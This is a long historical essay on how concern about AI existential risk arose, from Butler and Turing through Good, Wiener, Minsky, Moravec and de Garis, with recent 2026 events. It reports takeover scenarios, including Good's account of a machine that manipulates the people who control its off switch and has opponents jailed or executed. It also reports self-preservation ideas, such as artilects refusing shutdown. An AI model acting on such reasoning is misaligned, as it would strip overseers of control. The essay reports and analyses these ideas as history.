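# The rise of the AI existential-risk community: where its ideas came from and what made them prominent

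## What rose to prominence, and how to tell an origin from a trigger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part covers outcomes that people survive but can never recover from, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not qualify if civilisation could rebuild. Nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid strikes are the familiar candidates, and a growing number of people now put artificial intelligence at the top of the list.

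Not everyone finds the category useful. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes his title from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asks what could be *similarly* bad. He defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. For AI, the exposure is enormous because it includes every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. The hazard, he complains, is just "AI", a word people use for all sorts of things. Those who worry about existential risk would mostly accept the arithmetic but conclude that, with so much at stake, even a small probability deserves serious effort. Critics distrust this step because a large enough E can make almost any H look urgent.

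The existential-risk community is an informal group of researchers, writers, organisations and donors who treat such risks, above all from AI, as a priority. Some work at universities or charities, and many work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Benthall points out that the founders of these companies were often motivated partly by worry about these risks. Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety part of the community in 2024. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they traced its roots to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They found a fairly small group with close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust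 and reputation, and outsized influence on policy.

A *superintelligence*, called an "ultraintelligent machine" in older texts, is a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a superintelligence could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and machine intelligence might then grow very quickly. This is the *intelligence explosion*. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, which is harder than it sounds because the goal they write down can differ from the one they mean. *Transhumanism* is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. It matters to the history because many of the first people to organise around the dangers of superintelligence very much wanted to see it built.

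### How far the worry has come

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, appeared before the United Nations Security Council and asked governments to impose safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

A month later Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to future shareholders. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), it included a warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). Securities law obliges companies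 to list what might go wrong, and their lawyers tend to be exhaustive, so one shouldn't read the warning as a confession. But most companies list only risks such as competition, regulation and the state of the economy.

Then on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. They called it imperative both to set such a limit and to keep building smarter AI. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quoted their stronger statement that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it if that meant humanity losing control over its future. Altman and Brockman also warned that a system designed to follow human intentions might still be hard to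 control if it far exceeded human understanding, so on their view even successful alignment might not be enough.

The idea has also reached the general public, though polls differ on how concerned people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll the following month worded the question differently and found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

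Presidents and senators now feel they have to take a position on the dangers of AI, but they disagree about them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same Security Council meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or set up new global governance for it, and President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A history of how the worry spread can't settle whether it is correct.

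*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of possible research directions published in June 2020, opened by remarking that existential risk from AI was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" its writers knew of. The remark shows how much changed before the meeting in New York a little over six years later.

### Where accounts of the rise begin

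Accounts differ by decades on when concern about existential risk from AI began. Some start with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who described the intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s. Others start with Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who wrote from 1989 onwards about "artilects", his word for machines vastly more intelligent than humans. Still others start with an April 2000 essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, or with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many people date it to November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, because that is when they first heard of it.

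*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI written from inside the field, reaches back further than any of these. Its short history begins with fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, then moves to warnings by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and Good. For the present century, its list of people who examined existential risk from superintelligent machines starts with Bill Hibbard in 2001 and omits both Joy and de Garis. Yet other short histories give Joy's essay a prominent place and call it influential.

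Most of these accounts do not contradict one another. One writer asks who had the idea first, another how it reached the people who built organisations around it, and a third why presidents started talking about it when they did. These questions can have different answers, and arguments about "the origin" make no progress when nobody says which question they are trying to answer.

Three terms help distinguish origins from triggers. A *first statement* is the earliest known text that sets out an idea. A *carrier* is a person, text or forum that passed the idea on to the people who later organised around it. A *trigger* is an event without which prominence would have come much later or in a different form.

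The history of concern about asteroids and comets shows how far apart an origin and a trigger can be. In Thomas Medwin's 1824 account of his conversations with Lord Byron, the poet wonders whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at a comet that was about to destroy the earth. This was an early statement of the idea of planetary defence, but it led to nothing. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, which led scientists to take the danger seriously, and in 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to search for threatening objects. Little came of that either, at first. Then in July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left dark scars as wide as the earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked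 NASA for a search plan that same month, and by 1998 the agency had committed to finding 90% of the near-earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years.

Byron made something like a first statement of the idea, the Alvarez paper and the NASA working group were carriers, and the comet seems to have been the trigger. The proposal already existed, though, and might have been funded a few years later anyway. But without scientists who had a plan ready and could explain what the scars on Jupiter meant for the earth, the impacts might have interested only astronomers.

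### Four tests, and how each can mislead

The role a person, text or event played depends on whether it came first (priority), whom it reached (reach), who took it up (uptake), and what followed that was not already under way (consequence). A first statement needs only priority. A carrier needs uptake, but its audience can be tiny if it includes the right people. A trigger depends entirely on consequence and may contain no new idea.

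**Priority** is harder to establish than its reliance on dated texts suggests. An idea, the book that presents it and the organising that follows can all have different dates, and people cite whichever suits their argument. De Garis, for example, has writings from 1989 and a book from 2005. Sources can disagree even on the date of a single famous text. TASRA dates Good's paper to 1966, while many other accounts say 1965. The larger problem is deciding what counts as the same idea, because each looser definition moves the origin back another few decades. Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, but that is not yet a claim that they would kill everyone, and nothing in it resembles a research programme.

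Labels applied in hindsight can also make it seem that the field talked openly about extinction earlier than it did. TASRA lists technical papers from 2014 onwards as approaches to existential risk from superintelligent machines, though ARCHES had said in 2020 that no technical agenda known to its writers discussed that risk explicitly and at length. Both statements can be true if the earlier papers worked on the problem without spelling out the stakes.

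**Reach** is the size of an audience, usually measured by circulation, sales, press coverage and opinion polls. None of these shows that anyone was persuaded. The two American polls from the autumn of 2026 show how such figures can mislead. A person can be somewhat concerned that AI might threaten human survival and still deny that the risk is high, so 73% and 33% may well describe the same public. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm, and 52% chose the humans against 33% for the agents. Quoting the 73% alone would make the public seem far more preoccupied with rogue machines than it is. Audience size can also be a poor guide to influence. An essay in a national magazine may reach a great many readers who do nothing about it, while a mailing list with a few hundred subscribers may include half the people who go on to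 found something.

The evidence for **uptake** consists of citations and later organisers' accounts of what influenced them, and both need care. Citation counts are a tolerable measure for fields that publish in journals, but this community did much of its thinking elsewhere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes a large volume of writing on existential risk from AI, much of it informal or non-technical. A blog post that led fifty people to change careers may barely appear in an academic index. Citations can also overstate influence, because an author may reach a conclusion alone and only then look for a famous predecessor to cite, such as Turing.

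Testimony has its own problems. People who changed career after reading a book are more likely to remember the book than the friend who lent it to them, or the two years in which they did nothing about it. The witnesses also aren't independent. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about the dense networks and shared jargon, twenty people who name the same founding text may be repeating a story they learned from one another. Insiders who write the history are tempted, even in good faith, to pick ancestors who lend the subject dignity. In a technical paper, for example, they might trace it to Turing and Wiener rather than to a magazine essay. Critics are tempted to pick whichever founder is most embarrassing. Where they exist, letters, archived mailing lists and grant records from the time deserve more weight than later accounts from either group.

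That leaves **consequence**, which is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The usual substitute is the order of events, which is a poor guide when they happen close together. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a timeline of the years around Bostrom's book, which came out in the summer of 2014. It lists Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists in April 2014, and the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, in May. Later entries include an open letter from AI experts and a $10 million gift to that institute from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Anyone who credits the book with all of this has to explain the entries that came before it, but anyone who dismisses its influence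 has to explain why the money arrived only afterwards.

Similarly, the alarms of 2026 did not put AI on the UN Security Council's agenda. The council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, and it met on AI again in 2024. The new parts of its September 2026 meeting were the company chiefs' participation and their requests.

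Even with better archives, it would be hard to identify a trigger when two events happened close together and each would have been enough to make the worry prominent. If either had not happened, the other would still have made the worry prominent, so on a strict reading neither was a trigger, although prominence plainly had causes. The words "markedly later or in another form" soften this a little, because an event still counts if its absence would have delayed the movement by years or given it different leaders and demands. How many years count as "markedly" later is a judgement, and people who agree on every date can still disagree about it.

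## The first warnings about superior machines, 1863 to 1988

The oldest text that histories of AI risk usually cite is a letter to a newspaper by Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand who had read Darwin. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, which The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius, Butler treated clocks and steam engines as species. He reasoned that machines evolve because people keep and improve the ones that serve them well, a process he likened to natural selection in animals. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would in time become the inferior race.

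Butler expected the machines that succeeded humanity to keep people roughly as people keep dogs and horses, not to kill them. Humans would probably live more comfortably than before, because machines would need people to feed, repair and above all build them. He noticed that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was very remote. Then he called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was no longer possible, humanity's servitude had already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant this, since in the same letter he describes humanity longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines".

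Butler later reworked the letter as a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*. *TASRA* lists the 1863 text as fiction, a label that fits the novel better than the letter. The distinction matters a little because Butler reached later scientists as a novelist. Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he made a similar prediction in 1951, and Norbert Wiener mentioned Butler twice in 1960.

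In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, except for one survivor, an ending that Butler had left out. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics, an attempt to imagine safeguards that makers would build in from the start, though he based most of his plots on the ways such rules go wrong.

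The most striking of these stories, "The Machine" (1935) by the American science fiction writer John W. Campbell, is less well known. In it, a race on a distant planet builds thinking machines and sets them to work on scientific problems, including how to build a better thinking machine. The machine given that problem advances slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improves itself. Campbell didn't use the term "intelligence explosion", but he published this description of one twenty-four years before any scientist is known to have described one in detail. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to AI risk, compiled a timeline of such firsts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, written under the name lukeprog (2012). He credited the intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good and left out Campbell's story.

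### Turing on the radio, Wiener in *Science*

Turing gave two BBC radio talks about thinking machines in 1951. In the one broadcast on 15 May, he said that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, he said, they ought to feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years, if it came at all.

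The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), went further. Turing told the audience of *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme, that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon overtake "our feeble powers". Machines would not die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

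Turing gave no hint that anyone should prevent this, and he seems to have enjoyed the thought of intellectuals worrying about their jobs. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed the passage as comic-strip stuff, while other scholars read it as satire with a serious point. The text was published as an essay only after Turing's death, so for years it could influence only those who had heard the broadcast or knew him.

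Wiener's warning differs in that it applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture given in December 1959 and printed in *Science* the following May, disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was draughts programs that learned from past games by adjusting the weight they gave to pieces, mobility and other factors. After ten to twenty hours of play, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

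Wiener also argued that even if people can always work out why a machine did what it did, they may do so only long after it has finished. An off switch is no use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense where his limbs are, and so cannot stand up. He suggested that a bottle factory set to maximise output could ruin its owner with unsold stock before the owner learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

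Wiener expected machines to grant wishes as literally as the paw in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene once it is running, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire".

His gravest example was nuclear war. A machine could not learn to fight one from experience, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, it might follow a strategy that scored well but destroyed the country.

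This is recognisably the alignment problem. Wiener also thought that people wanted both intelligence and complete obedience from their machines, as slave-owners had from their slaves, and that the two were incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have ended up controlling their Roman masters.

Wiener's warning had also appeared earlier in fiction. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Wiener himself took most of his examples of literal-minded servants from fairy tales.

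### I. J. Good's argument, step by step

Good had broken German codes alongside Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the two had talked there about intelligent machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that people would one day put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". No scientist seems to have brought together self-improvement, extinction and the choice of the machines' goals before.

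He may have had part of the idea earlier. In a footnote three years later, he traced the notion of an explosive development in science to a page of a 1951 statistical journal, from the same year as Turing's talks.

That footnote is from the chapter *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which describes how the first such machine might come about. Good thought the main difficulty was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then be mostly a matter of money, and reaching that of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

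The famous version came in 1965. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces his acknowledgements, Good based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft in April 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
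2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish how large each improvement will be. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, after fifty generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% better than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises don't rule out the second case.

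In 1962 he had been more careful, saying only that it was "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become mentally unbalanced, as companies and countries can grow too large to run well. An associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take ages to solve them.

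A machine that designs better machines might cure diseases and leave everyone richer. The danger is that it might not be docile, and none of the earlier steps in the argument gives any reason to expect that it would be. The proviso about docility is also circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so they would have to rely on its advice before they had it under control.

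Good thought people should build it anyway. His 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out both this sentence and the proviso about docility. These omissions hide that he was keener on the machine than most people who later worried about it, and also more worried than most of its other supporters.

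In his 1962 chapter, Good also noted a problem that his famous paragraph leaves out: a selfish machine might not want to design a better one that would replace it. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting larger. He also wanted the world to end up with only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

### A proposal for an association

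In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. He reasoned that even if an early arrival was unlikely, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too soon to think about them. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

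In the same paper, Good argued against the idea that people could simply switch the machine off, which Turing had mentioned as something they might manage. In a passage lukeprog quotes at length, Good wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and could recommend that they be well paid. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary have those opponents imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that the machine would influence the people who controlled the switch, so its motivation was the thing to watch.

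Good also considered the worst case, in which machines without consciousness outlived humanity. Their society might be complex and interesting, but no one would be there to appreciate it, so he put its value at zero. He still thought it preferable to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged the value of those societies to be negative.

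Some people did read Good. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz nearly repeated Good's opening sentence, writing that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. But nobody is known to have taken up the association, and the 1970 paper's discussion of superintelligent machines seems to have gone uncited for about forty years. The paper did attract some attention at the time, but because Good had let slip details of his secret war work with Turing.

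### Minsky and Moravec

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, combined Wiener's worry with Good's in 1984. He argued that people who let a servant choose how to carry out a wish should expect accidents, and that giving the servant more freedom leads to more accidents. They may not discover until too late that the servant has misread their goals.

Minsky went further than Wiener and doubted that people have clear goals for a machine to misread. People say they know what they want but can't quite express it, and he thought they were deceiving themselves, because human goals are themselves ambiguous. That makes the problem much worse, since even a perfectly obedient machine would have no definite goal to follow. He thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to increase their own power. People would be tempted to build them to gain power and to avoid the effort of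 working out what they want. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such programs to put their own goals first.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competitive situations. Such machines could displace people as a cheaper rival takes a firm's customers, even if nobody gave them a bad goal and they neither misread people's wishes nor hated anyone.

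Cade had already applied a version of this argument to countries in 1966. Cade argued that a nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world, so its rivals would have to hand control to machines of their own or submit. The same year, D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes over the planet.

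Moravec described the threat but still recommended going ahead. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth or the sun will expand, and that a larger and more capable culture has a better chance of coping. It is somewhat awkward to accept one threat to human existence in order to escape others that may be thousands or billions of years away. His case makes more sense if the "culture" that survives includes the machines. Much of Bill Joy's later alarm came from a book that Moravec published in 1999.

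### The earliest statement of each idea

These are the earliest known statements, so someone could still find an older one. "Outside literature" means in a work that is neither fiction nor satire.

| Idea | Earliest known statement | Earliest known outside literature | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control | Butler's letter to The Press, 1863 | Turing, 1951 | 88 |
| Machines exterminate humanity | Čapek's *R.U.R.*, 1920 | Good, 1959 | 39 |
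| Machines improve themselves, faster and faster | Campbell's "The Machine", 1935 | Good, 1959 | 24 |
| Machines pursue a goal that people have specified badly | Williamson's "With Folded Hands", 1947 | Wiener, lecture of 1959 | 12 |
| Machines replace people through competition | Butler, 1863, in outline | Cade, 1966, for nations; Moravec, 1988, for machines against people | 103 |
| People need safeguards in advance | Butler, 1863 (destroy all machines); Asimov, 1942 (built-in rules) | Good, 1959 (the right aims); Good, 1970 (an association) | 96 |

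Literature comes first in every row, though some of the gaps depend on how strictly one reads the earlier text. For example, Butler described machines gaining ground on people, but he thought people were breeding the machines rather than competing with them, so a strict reader might remove him from the row on competition. The gap for self-improvement also shrinks to sixteen years if Good's 1951 page contains the idea. In a 1949 lecture that lukeprog lists as a near miss, the mathematician John von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity, machines could build other machines more complex and capable than themselves, in a process that could become "explosive". He was discussing how machines might reproduce, an ability Butler had thought remote.

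The scientists mostly added arguments. Campbell could simply describe a self-improving machine in a story, but Good had to give reasons for thinking that a real machine would improve itself. Good knew he was not the first to make his point, and remarked in 1965 that it was curious how seldom anyone made it outside science fiction. Every idea in the table was in print by 1989, when Hugo de Garis began to publish on artilects. He and Joy therefore originated none of these ideas, though they may have contributed to the rise of the worry in other ways.

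### Why no community formed

By 1970, most of the arguments for worrying about AI were already in print, along with a proposal for what to do next. Yet the first groups resembling the association Good had proposed appeared only in the 1990s and in 2000. There are several possible explanations for the delay, some better supported than others.

Disappointment with AI may well have cost Good some readers in the 1970s, but it can't explain the lack of concern in the 1960s. Some leading researchers then expected human-level machines within a couple of decades, yet they showed hardly any interest in safeguards. The setbacks came later. Funders lost patience with AI research in the mid-1970s, Good's date of 1978 passed, and investors lost patience in the late 1980s. Few people will join a society for controlling machines that show no sign of arriving, but the Extropians mailing list, an early forum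 for the worry, began in 1991, during the second slump.

Fear of nuclear war may also have left people less worried about machines. Nuclear war appears throughout the early texts. Wiener's worst case was a push-button war, Good proposed "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation in response, and both Cade and Jones wrote about rival powers.

In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good explained that his sentence about human survival dated from the Cold War. So the Cold War had made the machine look to him like a way to save humanity. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

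The idea of an intelligence explosion already appears in the IBM report of June 1959, and Good finished the first draft of his famous paper seven months before President Kennedy was assassinated. These dates make it harder to accept Barrat's further suggestion that the troubles of the 1960s, including the assassination, were on Good's mind as he arrived at the idea.

Fear of the bomb might have helped people organise against the dangers of machines, and one man's recollection doesn't show that it stopped others from doing so. Physicists worried about nuclear weapons had founded a magazine in 1945 and a series of international conferences in 1957, so scientists who wanted to organise against a danger of their own making had a model to copy.

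Enthusiasm for the machines may partly explain why the early warnings did not lead to an organised movement. Good in 1965 and Moravec, and arguably Turing, saw the danger but wanted the machines built, and a writer who concludes that humanity should hurry up is unlikely to campaign for caution. But enthusiasm did not rule out organising. Good asked for an association while still hoping for great things from the machines, and the transhumanists who finally organised in the 1990s were at least as enthusiastic as he had been.

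The remaining explanation, the lack of a place to meet, has the best evidence, though it is easy to overstate. The early warnings were scattered across a colonial newspaper, a pulp magazine, a radio programme, an IBM report and the first issue of a journal of environmental studies, where Good appealed for an association. Minsky's warning was an afterword to *True Names*, a science fiction story by Vernor Vinge. Even Good's famous 1965 paragraph is part of a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and assemblies of brain cells. Someone who read one of these texts and took it seriously had no obvious way to find the others, or anyone else who had read them.

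The early warnings remained scattered even though they had reach. Wiener published in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals in the world, and Good presented his ideas in January 1963 at the artificial intelligence sessions of a large engineering meeting. The people best placed to act on the argument had a chance to hear it there, but apparently continued their work as before.

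In 1991, the Extropians mailing list let a few people who did care talk to one another every day, wherever they lived. lukeprog describes hundreds of discussions there, which produced ideas that Nick Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which Vinge quoted Good's definition, gave the list's members a text to argue about. They already shared an interest in transhumanism in general when the list began, but much of the worry about AI grew out of their conversation. Good had nowhere to have that conversation in 1970, and an association without a mailing list would have needed a journal, meetings and members who could travel to them.

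## Hugo de Garis and the artilect war, 1989 to 2005

Hugo de Garis is an Australian who studied physics and mathematics and then spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. His book *The Artilect War* came out in 2005, according to *Hugo de Garis*, a biographical note from a few years later. Joy (2000) had published his own warning, *Why the future doesn't need us*, in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, so the book can't have prompted that essay or the reaction to it. But de Garis had been making most of the book's argument since 1989, almost eleven years before Joy's essay.

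De Garis first made his argument to his own profession, in a cover story for *AI Magazine*, which the main American association of AI researchers publishes. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them. Global politics would then center on whether humans or machines were to be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the question. No such conference seems to have been held in the 1990s, just as Good's proposed association seems not to have formed in the 1970s.

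In May 1989, a month before the article appeared, de Garis wrote a companion essay for philosophers, which the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* printed in 1990. A printout shows that the essay was on his laboratory's website on 20 March 1999, about a year before Joy's came out.

The date of the book's first draft is less certain. De Garis (2001) labelled the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* "Second Version" and wrote that he had tried to publish an earlier one in the United States "some years ago". A literary agent had told him that it was quite well written but "fantastical". He gives no date, but "some years" before early 2001 probably means before Joy's essay.

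De Garis's best-known prediction was public by 13 September 1999, when den Otter (1999), a member of the Extropians mailing list, sent the list a message titled *Artilects & stuff*. It quoted a statement in which de Garis called a war "killing billions of people" almost inevitable before the end of the 21st century. Den Otter apologised that this was probably "old hat" to most of the list.

### The argument of 1989

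In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared the AI researchers of the late 1980s with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the uranium atom would lead to. He added that an atomic bomb is at least "totally stupid", so people remain in control of it.

He accepted that people would also build clever machines that stayed obedient, but he worried about a kind he called the "Darwinian artilect". It would improve itself roughly as evolution improves a species, by trying out changes to its own structure and keeping the successful ones. The smarter it became, the faster and better it could redesign itself, until it reached a "take-off point" beyond which people would seem to it as mice seem to people. This is Good's intelligence explosion with an evolutionary mechanism added. The essay's subtitle uses Good's phrase "ultra intelligent machine",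 though Good isn't among its ten references.

De Garis then asked how such a machine could tell whether a change was an improvement. Every machine must have some top-level structures that determine how it works, and if it experiments on those, it has no higher standard for judging the result. Evolution has a crude standard, which is that whatever survives counts as better, and de Garis suspected that artilects might have to use it too. That would cause trouble among artilects, because they would not die of old age, and a modified offspring might refuse to let its parents switch it off when they decided that the experiment had failed. If they let it live, every experiment would add another immortal being that used up scarce resources. He thought artilects might respond by limiting their experiments and stagnating, by replacing old versions with new ones, or by migrating into space.

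The danger to people comes from the same experiments. Builders might give an artilect "moral circuits" that made it sympathetic to humans, but those circuits could change like any other part of it. After enough changes, an artilect short of materials might decide to get rid of the inferior species that consumed the most. People kill mosquitoes and cattle with few qualms, he pointed out, and nobody could be sure that an artilect would think differently about people. He rejected Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics for the same reason, writing that "Asimov's robots were not artilects." A rule built in at the start is no protection if the machine later makes random changes to itself.

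Wiener and Good wanted people to give machines the right aims. De Garis argued that even the right aims might not last. He may not have been the first to see this, but it is probably his best claim to have added to the argument about dangerous machines.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out a well-known reply in 2008, which Nick Bostrom later developed. A machine with a goal will judge every proposed change by that goal, including changes to the goal itself. If its goal is to protect people, it can foresee that a version of itself without that goal would protect them less, so it will reject the change. The goal gives the machine the standard that de Garis thought it would lack. But this only works if the machine can predict what a change will do, and de Garis assumed that its experiments would be random and unpredictable. The two sides disagree about whether a very intelligent machine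 would tinker with itself blindly or redesign itself on purpose. In his own research at the time, de Garis evolved neural networks by random mutation and selection, which may be why blind tinkering seemed so natural to him.

He also considered whether people could agree not to build artilects. He expected artilects within 20 to 50 years, which he thought was too soon for a world state that could enforce a ban. He predicted that military powers would argue they couldn't stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and that the research would go on until it was too late. He proposed creating a skeleton world government within a generation, which he thought was less naive than it sounded because telecommunications and a world language were spreading so fast.

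De Garis then asked whether a ban, if it held, should last for ever. He thought some people would say that humanity had a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He called them Cosmists, because the artilects would probably leave the earth for the wider cosmos, and called their opponents "Terras", which he later changed to Terrans. He expected a bitter conflict between the two groups on "a planetary and military scale". One way to avoid it would be to send the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there and suffer the consequences, but some Terrans might object even to that, since the artilects could come back.

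### What the later versions added

The 1989 essay already described the conflict between Cosmists and Terrans, but not the death toll. In the 2001 draft, de Garis explained how he thought the war would start. Terrans would see that the risk from artilects is zero only if nobody ever builds one. Once the Cosmists looked likely to succeed, the Terrans would set out to kill them, reasoning that a few million deaths were justified to save billions of people. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) added that the Cosmists would expect this and prepare to defend themselves.

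He arrived at billions of deaths, or "gigadeath", by starting from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the 20th century and extending the upward trend to the weapons of the late 21st. But the 200 million covers all the century's wars, purges and genocides, so it is a poor guide to how many people a single war would kill. The estimate also has nothing to do with artilects, which only give people a reason to fight. De Garis defined gigadeath as the likely toll of "any major late 21st century war", in a passage quoted in *Hugo de Garis*, a recent copy of his Wikipedia entry.

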